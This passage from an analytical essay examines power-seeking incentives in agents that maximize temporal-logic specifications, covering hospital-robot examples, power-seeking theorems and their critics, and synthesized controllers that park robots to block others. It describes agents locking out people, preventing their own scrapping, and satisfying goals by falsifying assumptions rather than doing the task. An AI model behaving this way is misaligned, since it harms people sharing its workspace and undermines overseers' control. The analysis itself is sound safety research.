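which is greater than $0.999^T$ for every *d* smaller than T. With T at 1,000, a 100-step detour raises the chance of success from 0.368 to 0.827. Even a 900-step detour raises it to 0.402.

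For a reach-avoid task, a later deadline has a much smaller effect. On the three-step route to the ward, the robot is exposed to the orderly for three steps whether T is 5 or 5,000. A later deadline gives it time for longer detours, but no detour can raise its chance of success by more than 0.0588, the chance that the direct route fails. For an avoid-until-T task, the corresponding limit rises with T, from 0.005 at five steps to 0.632 at 1,000.

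Adding "and stay there" to a delivery therefore gives the robot much more to gain from locking the panel. Suppose the orderly, panel and three-step route are the same, but the robot must remain at the ward until step 50. Going straight there now succeeds with probability $0.98^{50}$, or 0.364, because the 2 per cent risk at each step continues after arrival. If the robot first spends two steps locking the panel, it succeeds with probability $0.98^2 \times 0.999^{48}$, or 0.915. Locking the panel therefore raises the chance of success by 0.551, compared with 0.016 for the simple delivery.

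### Tasks without a horizon

If the fridge must stay cold forever, the formula has probability 0 on both the ordinary supply and the backup. With any constant risk *r* above zero, the chance of lasting T steps is $(1-r)^T$, which falls towards 0 as T grows. An exact maximizer whose only option is to cut the risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent therefore gains nothing by doing so, even though the fridge would last ten times as long on average.

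The robot gains only if it can drive the risk towards zero quickly enough. Let $r_t$ be the risk at step *t*, always below 1. The chance of never failing is the product of all the terms $1 - r_t$, which is above zero exactly when the sum of the risks is finite. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves at every step, the sum is 0.2 per cent and the fridge stays cold forever with probability 0.998. If the risk at step *t* is instead 0.1 per cent divided by *t*, it still tends to zero, but the sum grows without limit. The fridge then fails eventually with probability 1, although it has a 98.6 per cent chance of staying cold for a million steps.

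A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions, so the robot can't keep finding new ways to reduce a positive risk. It must reach a set of states where it can keep the risk at exactly zero. The best policy for "avoid forever" is therefore the one most likely to reach such a set before anything goes wrong. If zero risk requires sole control of the hospital's power supply, a partial share is worth nothing to the robot unless it helps the robot get the rest.

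Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. He argues that even a superintelligence that cares only about what happens within a small region of space, such as its home planet, would have a reason to gather resources from far outside it, because they could help it plan better and build stronger defences. He expects further resources to take less effort to acquire as technology matures, so the accumulation might continue indefinitely despite steeply diminishing returns. His argument depends on this falling effort and on a goal with no fixed end. If the goal ended at a fixed time T, the agent would have no use for defences finished after T.

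A specification to visit the dock infinitely often creates a narrower incentive, which is to prevent permanent shutdown. Suppose an orderly sometimes switches the patrol robot off for an hour, and a nurse always switches it back on. The robot misses some visits but still makes infinitely many, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1 and has nothing to gain from locking the panel. If the orderly instead has a fixed, nonzero chance of scrapping the robot at each step, the robot satisfies the formula with probability 0 unless it finds a way to end that threat.

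The second case shows that a continuation can be logically possible but physically impossible. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every finite trace can be continued to satisfy, but their definition allows any conceivable continuation. A scrapped robot's trace could logically continue with endless visits to the dock, even though the robot will never make them in the actual building.

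### What happens after the formula is settled

Bollig proves that once a monitor has reported "true" or "false", no later observation can change its report. From then on, every policy is optimal.

The formula does not make the robot stop. If the robot reaches the ward at step 3 of 10, it has seven steps left, and its software still has to pick between equally good actions and may pick "drive forward". Engineers can end the run at delivery or add a shutdown timer, but they have to build either one into the system separately.

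Any other term in the robot's objective, however small, now determines what it does. A slight penalty for using energy would make it stand still. A leftover bonus for visiting new places, which some training methods use to encourage exploration, would make it wander around the hospital.

As LeCun pointed out, a robot that has brought the coffee has no reason to resist being turned off. But it gains nothing by cooperating either, so it may block the switch just because of how its software chooses between equally good actions.

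An agent that can no longer satisfy its specification is as indifferent to what happens next as one that has already satisfied it. Suppose the delivery robot strays into the isolation room at step 2. Its satisfaction probability is then 0 whatever it does, so it loses nothing by staying in the room, or by leaving and going in again. The formula $\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$ gives the robot a reason to avoid only its first visit, so a manager can't rely on it to protect the isolation room after that.

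Nothing that happens after the deadline counts, because it is outside the trace. If the robot locked the orderly's panel on the way to the ward, it has no reason to unlock it afterwards. If the fridge robot drains the backup supply by step T, the operating theatre may have no power at step T + 1, but the robot's score is the same as if the supply were full. A shorter horizon therefore reduces the gain from most detours and also removes any reason to leave the building in working order for longer than the task takes.

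### When the agent cannot see whether it has finished

A physical robot doesn't read the true labels as the automaton does, but has to infer them from its sensors.

Bollig treats this as a question of knowledge. A monitor that observes only some of the facts reports "true" if the formula holds on every run compatible with what it has observed, "false" if it fails on every such run, and a question mark otherwise. In some systems, runs with a fault and runs without one produce exactly the same observations, so the monitor will keep reporting a question mark however long it watches with the same sensors.

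Most sensors are in between, and there the robot needs probabilities. Suppose a hospital orders exactly one box of medicine for a ward, to be there at step T. The robot has pushed a box through a hatch, and nobody will move it. The robot believes that the box landed in the right place with probability 0.95. Its scanner gives a positive reading 99 per cent of the time if the box is there, and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, after one positive reading the probability that the box is there is

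$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.99}{0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.10} \approx 0.9947$$

If the errors are independent, a second positive reading raises the probability to 0.9995 and a third to 0.99995. No number of readings raises it to 1.

The robot gains from scanning only if it can act on the result. Scanning doesn't move the box. A positive reading would raise the robot's estimate, but a negative one would lower it to 0.174, and the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 0.95. Bostrom notes that in standard models information never has negative value, but has no value if it will not affect any decision.

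Suppose it can. Delivering a replacement takes four steps and always works, but if the first box was there after all, the ward ends up with two and the task fails. The robot scans once, which takes one step, and delivers a replacement only if the reading is negative. It succeeds if the box is there and the reading is positive, or if the box is missing and the reading is negative:

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.9855$$

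One scan raises the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.9855. With the best decision rule, three scans raise it to 0.9983 and four to 0.9993. Each scan takes another step, and the robot must keep four steps in reserve for the replacement. If it has only four steps left when it first considers scanning, a scan is worth nothing because the robot would have too few steps left to act on the result.

If the order were for at least one box instead of exactly one, the robot wouldn't need the scanner, because it could deliver a second box without looking. An agent that is unsure whether it has done enough has more reason to check when extra output is harmful, because it can't safely produce a surplus.

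Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips is in the same position. It uses extra resources to verify the paperclips and, "if necessary, to take corrective action". The tests are valuable because the agent can correct problems they reveal. Bostrom adds that the agent would keep acquiring resources to run more tests, as long as this had no relevant downside. Even a small risk that further testing would damage the paperclips could stop it.

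Bostrom gives his agent no deadline, so it always has time for another test and another repair. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his later book, suggests research on whether such limited goals can be specified better, so that a request for ten paperclips doesn't commit the universe to making success slightly more probable. A deadline is a partial answer. If the agent must make the 32 paperclips by step T, no test after T can lead to a correction that counts, so the agent gains nothing from testing further.

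Before the deadline T, the agent can still gain from acquiring resources. The deadline limits how many tests it can run one after another, but not how many it can run at the same time. A robot with six steps left has time for only two scans in a row before it must start on a replacement. If it can borrow ten scanners from other wards without losing a step, it can run twenty scans in the same time.

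## Do the theorems about power-seeking apply to these goals?

Researchers have turned parts of the instrumental convergence thesis into theorems, but these theorems only partly cover temporal-logic tasks. Their conclusions are often weaker for goals scored only 0 or 1 than for other goals, and the best-known results concern most goals rather than any particular one. If the theorems fully covered these tasks, an engineer could predict, without working out any probabilities, that a delivery robot will look for detours.

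### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the world into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions are available only if it assigns certain resources to that region. Actions can use up or produce resources, and nothing happens by chance. The agent's utility is a sum with one term per region, and each term depends only on that region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

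Suppose the agent can extract resources from such a region without a lasting loss of resources, using only those that its plan for the other regions leaves idle. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one optimal plan then does so. They also prove that *every* optimal plan does so if the extracted resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could.

In their example, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. In any region, the agent can burn one bit per step to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip a bit. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has 100 bits and a weight of zero, and the other regions start with at least 100 zeros between them, every optimal plan burns at least 99 of those 100 bits.

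The same agent could instead have a goal worth 1 if a particular bit, which starts at 0, is 1 at the end, and worth 0 otherwise. Flipping that bit takes one unit of energy, so the agent has to burn one bit somewhere. Burning more neither helps nor hurts, so a plan that burns every available bit in the region is still optimal, but so is a plan that burns only one.

The same is true of any all-or-nothing goal in this model. Because nothing happens by chance, the best result without the region's resources is either 1 (success) or 0 (failure). If it is 1, no plan can do better, so the agent may take the resources but doesn't need them. If it is 0, the agent must take them whenever they make the task possible.

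The hospital robot's reason to lock the panel comes entirely from chance, which the model leaves out. If we add chance, "a better result elsewhere" means a higher probability of satisfying the specification, and the engineer must again check whether $p^* > p_M$.

A deadline and the product process fit into the model with some effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares let the agent decide when to stop, but an engineer could add a step counter to a region's state, along with the automaton that tracks the formula. Everything the formula mentions would have to be in that region too, because a region's next state depends only on its current state and the action taken there. A detour also delays the model's agent less than it delays the hospital robot. The agent acts in all regions at once, so it can take resources from one region while it works in another, whereas the robot has to stop walking to lock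 a panel.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also show that an agent that cares a little about a region will still take its resources if they add more to its utility elsewhere than the most it could lose in that region. For a goal worth at most 1, the gain elsewhere is at most $1 - p_M$, so a small concern can be enough to protect the region, as with the penalty λ for locking the panel.

They also argue that a powerful agent with no preferences about humans would probably strip the Earth's biosphere, where each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. It would leave the biosphere alone only if the drawbacks of taking the energy outweighed the benefits. An agent whose goal is to set as many bits as possible to 1 can use more energy until every bit is 1, but a delivery robot with a full battery may have no use for more.

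### Most reward functions favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) hold the environment fixed and ask how many reward functions make each action optimal. In a simplified version of their main example, an agent can either shut down permanently or go right, where it can settle in either of two states. If one of these three end states is worth 1 and the others 0, going right is optimal in two of the three possible cases.

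There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and list all the variants that assign the same rewards to different states. They call this list an orbit. "Most reward functions favour going right" means that in every orbit, at least as many variants favour going right as favour shutting down.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that most reward functions favour action A over action B if swapping some pairs of states turns the options after B into part of the options after A. The agent must also have no way to reach the states involved except through these actions. A further theorem shows that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future ends up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes if the same kind of swap turns the smaller set into part of the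 larger. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

The paper defines the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where γ is the discount rate, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from *s* under the reward function *R*, and the average is over some distribution of reward functions. With rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state on the right has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

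Agents sometimes head for the state with less power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which moving to a state with power 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3, while moving to a state with power 3/4 is optimal with probability only 1/3.

These theorems can apply to a goal worth 0 or 1, because they allow any rewards and every variant of a 0-or-1 reward function is also a 0-or-1 reward function.

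The horizon is harder to fit because these agents collect reward forever, whereas the delivery ends after T steps. The average-reward theorem can still apply to the product process if *delivered* and *failed* are permanent and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in *delivered*. Its average reward then equals the satisfaction probability. Discounted reward fits less well because it also favours arriving early. In the orderly example, a robot with a discount rate below about 0.991 should go straight to the ward, even though locking the panel first makes delivery more likely.

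But even the average-reward theorem doesn't cover the orderly example, because it requires one option to contain a copy of the other. The direct route ends in *delivered* with probability 0.9412 and in *failed* with probability 0.0588. If the robot locks the panel first, the probabilities are 0.9575 and 0.0425. Swapping the two end states doesn't turn one pair of probabilities into the other, so neither option contains such a copy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make this requirement hard to meet.

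If the robot has only these two routes, counting by hand shows that exactly half of the orbit favours the detour, although the hospital's own formula clearly favours it. The orbit has two variants. The one that rewards *delivered* favours locking the panel, and the one that rewards *failed* favours going direct.

An engineer could break the tie by keeping more detail in the end states, such as by separating (switched off, *failed*) from (corridor, *failed*) and (lift, *failed*). If the robot could choose freely among these end states, staying on would be optimal for most reward functions. But some of those functions would reward the robot for ending up in the lift with the medicine undelivered, and no hospital would want that.

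### Agents that don't maximize exactly

Trained agents rarely find an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. They call the procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every setting that makes it favour A has *n* variants that make it favour B, with no variant counted twice. They prove that among all the variants of a given setting, called its orbit, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A.

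Exact maximizers can meet this condition, and so can much cruder procedures. For example, a procedure that picks an outcome at random regardless of its setting meets it whenever B is larger than A, although one that always picks the same outcome from A does not.

The theorems' main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. The reward depends only on what is on the screen at step 1,000. The game has far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so an exact maximizer leaves the room under most reward functions.

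This result has a finite horizon and allows rewards of 0 and 1. A single screen at step 1,000 wouldn't show whether a robot had passed through the isolation room at step 400, so a reach-avoid goal would need the automaton's state on the screen. Turner and Tadepalli also allow whole trajectories to be used as the outcomes instead. Of the three papers, theirs therefore fits temporal-logic tasks best.

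The paper also considers goals that someone might really set, which give a fixed number of points for each type of item the player is carrying. Suppose a learning algorithm can explore three rooms beyond the first, and each type of item has a different positive value. If the agent stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword outside, and swapping the two values makes the agent leave to get the sword. This shows only that at least as many assignments of values favour leaving as staying, which is much weaker than the enormous ratio for rewards assigned arbitrarily to screens.

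Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning agent, can't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of item values will make it leave. Wells and colleagues' software computes an optimal policy for whatever formula it receives, so it is highly retargetable by design.

### What "most specifications" depends on

Suppose a robot makes two moves in a building where nothing happens by chance. It first either enters a service passage (the direct action) or fetches a master key (the detour). It then turns left, turns right or goes straight on. In the passage, all three choices lead to the same place, but with the key they lead to three rooms with different labels. The direct action therefore allows one trace, and the detour allows three.

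A specification for this robot is a list of acceptable traces. Any set of traces of a fixed length can be written as a finite-trace formula, because a formula can spell out a trace label by label. For example,

$$(\neg g \land \neg h) \land \mathsf{X}\,(g \land \neg h \land \neg\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{true})$$

is true only of the trace in which neither fact holds at the first step, only *g* holds at the second, and there is no third. Joining several such formulas with "or" gives any list of traces.

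Now toss a coin for each of the robot's four traces to decide whether it is acceptable, which makes all 16 specifications equally likely. The detour is strictly needed if the direct trace is unacceptable and at least one of the other three is acceptable:

$$\tfrac12 \times \left(1 - \tfrac18\right) = \tfrac{7}{16}$$

The direct action is strictly needed if its trace is acceptable and the other three are not, which has probability 1/16. The remaining eight of the 16 specifications are ties. Both actions can succeed in seven of them, and neither can in the eighth.

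| Acceptable traces | Specifications | Only the detour works | Only the direct action works | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is an orbit, since reassigning "acceptable" to different traces doesn't change how many are acceptable. In every row, at least three times as many specifications need the detour as need the direct action, as Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires.

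The theorem compares only the specifications that strictly favour one action, so it can hold even when nearly every specification is a tie. If the direct action led to 10 traces and the detour to 30, only about one specification in 1,000 would need the detour and about one in a billion would need the direct action. Either action would work for almost all the rest. Chance events in the building would break many of these ties, because two routes that can both succeed rarely do so with exactly the same probability, but which route is more likely to succeed depends on the building.

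The count also depends on which runs are treated as different. If the engineer lists the robot's actions instead of the labels, turning left and turning right in the passage are different histories even though they lead to the same place. Each first move then leads to three histories, and the asymmetry disappears. It also disappears if the three rooms behind the locked doors all have the same label.

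| What counts as a distinct run | Direct action | Detour | Only the detour works | Only the direct action works | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, with the three rooms labelled differently | 1 | 3 | 7/16 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Traces, with one label for all three rooms | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sequences of actions | 3 | 3 | 7/64 | 7/64 | 25/32 |

Turner reached the same conclusion about utility functions over action-observation histories, which are records of everything the agent did and saw. Instrumental convergence disappears for most such functions. A dead agent that keeps pressing buttons can produce as many different records as a living one, even if it always sees the same black screen. If the records contain only observations, the dead agent can produce only one, and instrumental convergence returns. Traces of labels resemble observation records, unless the engineer includes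 the robot's actions among the labelled facts.

In Turner and Tadepalli's example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, changing what the rewards attach to reverses the prediction. The player has five possible first actions and will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If rewards attach to the first action itself, most reward functions favour one of the four fatal actions. If they attach to the states the player can reach later, most favour climbing down.

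Human-written formulas are also a tiny and unusual part of any such count. With two facts and five steps there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible traces, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ specifications, or about 10³⁰⁸. The formula $\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$ accepts 682 of the traces. Its orbit contains every other way of choosing 682 traces, and nearly all of these have no pattern that anyone would recognize as a task. Formulas of at most 40 symbols, built from the two facts, "true", a pair of brackets and seven logical symbols, can express fewer than one in 10²⁶⁵ of the specifications.

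This weakens any inference from "most specifications" to the particular formula an engineer writes, whether the conclusion is that the formula encourages acquiring resources or that it doesn't. The missing asymmetry for action-observation histories doesn't show that the delivery robot is safe, because nobody chose its formula by deciding at random which histories satisfy it. People tend to write formulas about a few facts they care about, and resources can help make those facts true whether or not they help produce a history from a randomly chosen set.

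### What critics and defenders make of the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He argues that the case for existential risk needs the third claim and that the theorems don't establish it. In an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he examined how the theorems, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, bear on that risk.

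Thorstad uses himself as an example of why an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

This gap almost disappears for software that only maximizes the probability of satisfying one formula, because the software has no other goals to weigh against the formula. The gap remains for an agent that receives the formula as an instruction and has acquired other values in training. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The reply was no, on moral grounds. One answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about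 what an agent would do while working on a task.

Getting from power-seeking to catastrophe takes a much larger step when the task is bounded. In the orderly example, the robot has a reason to lock one panel because doing so raises its chance of delivering the medicine by 1.6 percentage points. To show that the same robot would seek control of the hospital, someone would have to describe a plan for taking control that raises that chance by even more.

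Thorstad also objects to counting the ways an agent's values could be reassigned. He describes an agent that can end up in several states and prefers being shut down to all the others. Most ways of reassigning its values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The counts also don't show that it could easily have had different values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but having many worse options doesn't mean they helped by luck.

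Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They write that some variants may be more likely than others in practice, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But they add that it may be hard to find a variant that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Counting variants can support that reply if designers know little about which goal their training process will produce. It supports the reply much less when the designers have written the goal as a formula and the software maximizes exactly that.

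Another of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If defenders accept this, designers could deal with the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. If they instead reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, then the number of states no longer matters, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

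In a temporal-logic specification, the labels resolve this dilemma. If every state in Dreamland has the same label, all stays of the same length produce the same trace, and the size of the network makes no difference. If each state has its own label, most formulas over those labels will give the robot a reason to go to Dreamland. The hospital's formula uses only *g* and *h*, so it gives the robot no reason to go to Dreamland in either case.

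The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has analysed instrumental convergence using decision theory. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But he argues that disempowering humans might not preserve options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. He also distinguishes between keeping an option open and maximizing the chance that it stays open. The hospital robot can still deliver the medicine if it leaves the panel alone, so locking the panel only makes an existing option more likely to last. A general tendency to preserve options therefore wouldn't lead the robot to lock the panel, but maximizing the satisfaction probability would.

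Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, took a middle position in 2025. He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for many different goals, but thought it might be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. An engineer who writes the goal as a formula knows what it is, and can compare options by their probability of satisfying the formula without ranking them by power.

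### What this means for one known formula

The counting theorems are most useful to someone who doesn't yet know the formula. Suppose a company sells the same robot to 1,000 hospitals, and each hospital will write its own specifications. The company might reasonably ask how many of those specifications will make it worthwhile for the robot to lock the panel. It should still weight specifications by how likely hospitals are to write them, rather than count every permutation equally.

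Once a hospital has chosen $\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$, whether that goal creates an incentive to seek power depends on the building. In the orderly example, locking the panel is worthwhile if it takes two steps but not if it takes three, even though the formula and its orbit are the same in both cases.

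## Do controllers computed from a specification block others to satisfy it?

A controller computed from a specification can block others when the specification requires something only if a condition holds, because the controller can satisfy it by making the condition false. Software that computes controllers from temporal-logic formulas has produced controllers that park a robot permanently where another robot has to pass.

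### Computing a strategy for every allowed environment

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a temporal-logic specification. *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) presents it as an alternative to writing a program by hand and then checking it against the specification. Synthesis software treats the problem as a game in which, at each step, the environment chooses inputs, such as where people stand and which doors are open, and the controller responds with an action. The software searches for a strategy that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. The game has no probabilities, and the controller does not learn from experience.

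Engineers usually have to add conditions before such a strategy exists. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, report that initial specifications are often unrealizable, commonly because their assumptions about the environment are incomplete. A robot can't guarantee to patrol two rooms if the door between them might stay shut forever. The engineer therefore writes

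$$A \rightarrow G$$

where *A* is an assumption about the environment, such as "the door is open infinitely often", and *G* is the guarantee that the controller must deliver. Requiring both *A* and *G* wouldn't work, because the robot can't force the door open. Much of this research uses a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its long-run assumptions and guarantees have the form "always eventually", and software can solve it much faster than full LTL.

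A specification that requires a controller to keep its guarantees if the environment keeps its assumptions is violated only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the controller a payoff of 0 in that case and 1 in the other three. The controller can therefore do as well by making an assumption false as by keeping its guarantees. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a door that never opens while a patrol robot is standing just inside it. If the robot stands there forever, the assumption that the door keeps opening is false, and the robot satisfies its specification without patrolling.

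GR(1) tools use a stricter reading of the implication, which prevents blocking in some cases. Suppose a specification assumes that a ward calls the robot infinitely often but never repeats a call before getting an answer, and requires the robot to answer each call at the next step. Under the plain implication, the robot can ignore the first call. The ward is then not allowed to call again, so the assumption of infinitely many calls fails. Under the strict reading, a controller loses if it breaks a safety guarantee before the environment breaks a safety assumption, so the robot loses if it ignores the call. But Bloem and colleagues show that if the robot must answer "eventually" instead of "at the next step", the guarantee is no longer a safety property, and the robot can again win by ignoring the call.

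### The robot that parks in the maze

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two robots share a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot starts in the lower right and must visit the lower right and upper left corners infinitely often. The other robot starts in the lower left, and the specification assumes that it visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often. At each step the other robot moves first, then the controlled robot. Each can move at most one cell and cannot enter an occupied one.

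Both robots can complete their rounds. The controlled robot waits in its corner until the other has gone up through the passage, then enters the lower middle cell. When the other robot reaches the upper right, the controlled robot moves up and turns left to its own goal. They return in the same way.

Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, a widely used GR(1) tool, and got a different strategy:

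1. If the other robot enters the passage at its first move, the controlled robot waits for it to reach the upper row. It then drives to the lower left corner, which the other robot has to revisit, and stays there forever.
2. If the other robot doesn't move at first, the controlled robot drives into the middle passage and stays there forever.

In both cases the other robot can't keep visiting its two corners, so the assumption is false, which satisfies the specification. The controlled robot never reaches the upper left corner, so it doesn't complete its own task either.

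The hospital robot locks the orderly's panel only as a means to delivering the medicine. The maze robot's formula, $A \rightarrow G$, is equivalent to $\neg A \lor G$, so stopping the other robot is itself one of the two ways to satisfy it. The maze is therefore weak evidence that agents gather resources for the sake of a task, but good evidence for the narrower claim that an exact solver with no training and no drive to survive will occupy space that others need if doing so satisfies the formula.

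The intended strategy satisfies the formula against every possible environment, so the solver didn't need to block anyone. The blocking strategy satisfies it too, and the solver's method of calculation determines which of the two it returns. Ehlers and colleagues explain why this method favours blocking. The solver works backwards from winning positions and selects the moves it finds first. In the first round it finds positions where the environment has no legal move left, sometimes before it finds moves that bring the robot closer to its goal. The calculation also doesn't distinguish waiting for a door that can open from waiting beside a door that the robot itself is holding shut.

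Ties can also cause damage even when there is no assumption to break. Maoz and Ringert built a Lego forklift and synthesized its controller. Their specification didn't forbid lifting cargo that was already lifted, so the controller tried to lift it again and destroyed the lifting mechanism.

### How often does this happen?

Majumdar and colleagues write that slugs and similar tools regularly produce such strategies in practice. In their tests, the standard algorithm produced strategies that blocked the other robot in all five maze sizes they tried. They then made blocking impossible by letting the other robot move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled one. With this change, the same algorithm produced strategies that carried out the patrol.

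| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Algorithm that rules out blocking | Standard algorithm, other robot can jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | blocks; 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s | 35 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | blocks; 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s | 1,119 states, 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | blocks; 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s | 3,926 states, 37 s |
| 63 × 2 | blocks; 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s | 4,938 states, 2 s |

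The blocking strategies are also far smaller, because a parked robot has little to keep track of, so an engineer who wanted the smallest controller would choose one that blocks.

These mazes are all versions of one puzzle, which the researchers designed to show the effect. Ehlers and colleagues had found something similar four years earlier in a different workspace, a 15-by-8 grid where a robot patrols between two places and shares the floor with a moving obstacle. The specification assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away if the robot and obstacle stay next to each other for long. With the obstacle in a corner, the robot running the slugs controller headed for its goal only if it was already very close to that goal. Otherwise it could drive over to the obstacle and pen it in.

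A specification is *non-well-separated* if it allows a controller to prevent the environment from meeting the specification's assumptions. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) checked 79 specifications and found that this was common. But a controller computed from such a specification doesn't always block the environment, so their result doesn't show how often controllers do so.

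The software replaces the controller's guarantee with one that nothing can satisfy, then checks whether the controller can still satisfy the specification. In the hospital example, this is like making the ward unreachable and checking whether the robot can still satisfy "if the door keeps opening, I reach the ward". If it can, it must be doing so by keeping the door shut.

The problem still affects people who build real robots. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) use slugs to compute supervisors, the programs that decide which of a robot's abilities to use next. They tested several ways of writing specifications on a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. One way of handling retries after failed actions produced strategies that were formally correct but could enter loops from which the robot could never reach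 its goal. These loops don't always involve blocking, because a specification may also allow an action to keep failing. Conner and colleagues now audit every computed strategy, and their software won't turn it into a working controller if the audit confirms such a loop.

### Leaving the environment a way to keep its assumptions

An engineer could rewrite the assumption so that the door may stay shut while the robot stands next to it. Ehlers and colleagues argue that such exceptions can be numerous and hard to find, and that listing them all would defeat the purpose of synthesis. Majumdar and colleagues instead leave the formula unchanged and require the strategy to be *non-conflicting*. After every finite history, the environment must still have some way to meet its long-run assumptions while the controller keeps following its strategy.

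Let $L(f)$ be the set of infinite runs that can occur when the controller follows strategy *f*, let $L_A$ be the set of runs in which the environment's assumptions hold, and let pfx give all the finite beginnings of a set of runs. The requirement is

$$\mathrm{pfx}(L(f)) = \mathrm{pfx}(L(f) \cap L_A)$$

In the maze, the history that ends with the controlled robot parked in the lower-left corner violates this condition. The controlled robot will never leave, so the other robot cannot visit that corner again in any continuation.

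No formula about single traces can express this requirement. Suppose a robot stands against a door, and at each step a nurse either rings a bell or doesn't. For any endless pattern of rings, the robot could be built to stay put as long as the nurse follows that pattern and to step aside for good the first time she departs from it. This robot is non-conflicting, because she can always depart from the pattern and then open the door as often as she likes. But if she follows the pattern forever, the trace is identical to that of a robot that never moves.

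The same is true for every pattern, so a formula that accepts all the obliging robots must accept every trace that the immovable robot can produce, and therefore the immovable robot too. The robots differ in what would have happened if the nurse had rung differently, which a single trace doesn't show. Majumdar and colleagues note that a branching-time logic, which describes the tree of possible continuations, can express the condition as $\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,F_A$. This means that from every point the system can reach, some continuation leads to a state in $F_A$, the set of states that the environment must keep visiting.

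The remedy is slower than the standard method but still practical. The standard GR(1) algorithm nests three calculations, each of which grows or shrinks a set of states until the set stops changing. The new algorithm nests four. If the software handles whole sets of states at once, the number of steps still grows at most with the square of the number of states. Majumdar and colleagues found the new algorithm about ten times slower on the maze with more rows. Ehlers and colleagues had a nearly identical remedy, which also requires that some continuation satisfy the guarantees. Their algorithm took 464 seconds on a maze of 32 by 32 cells, compared with 28 for the standard method.

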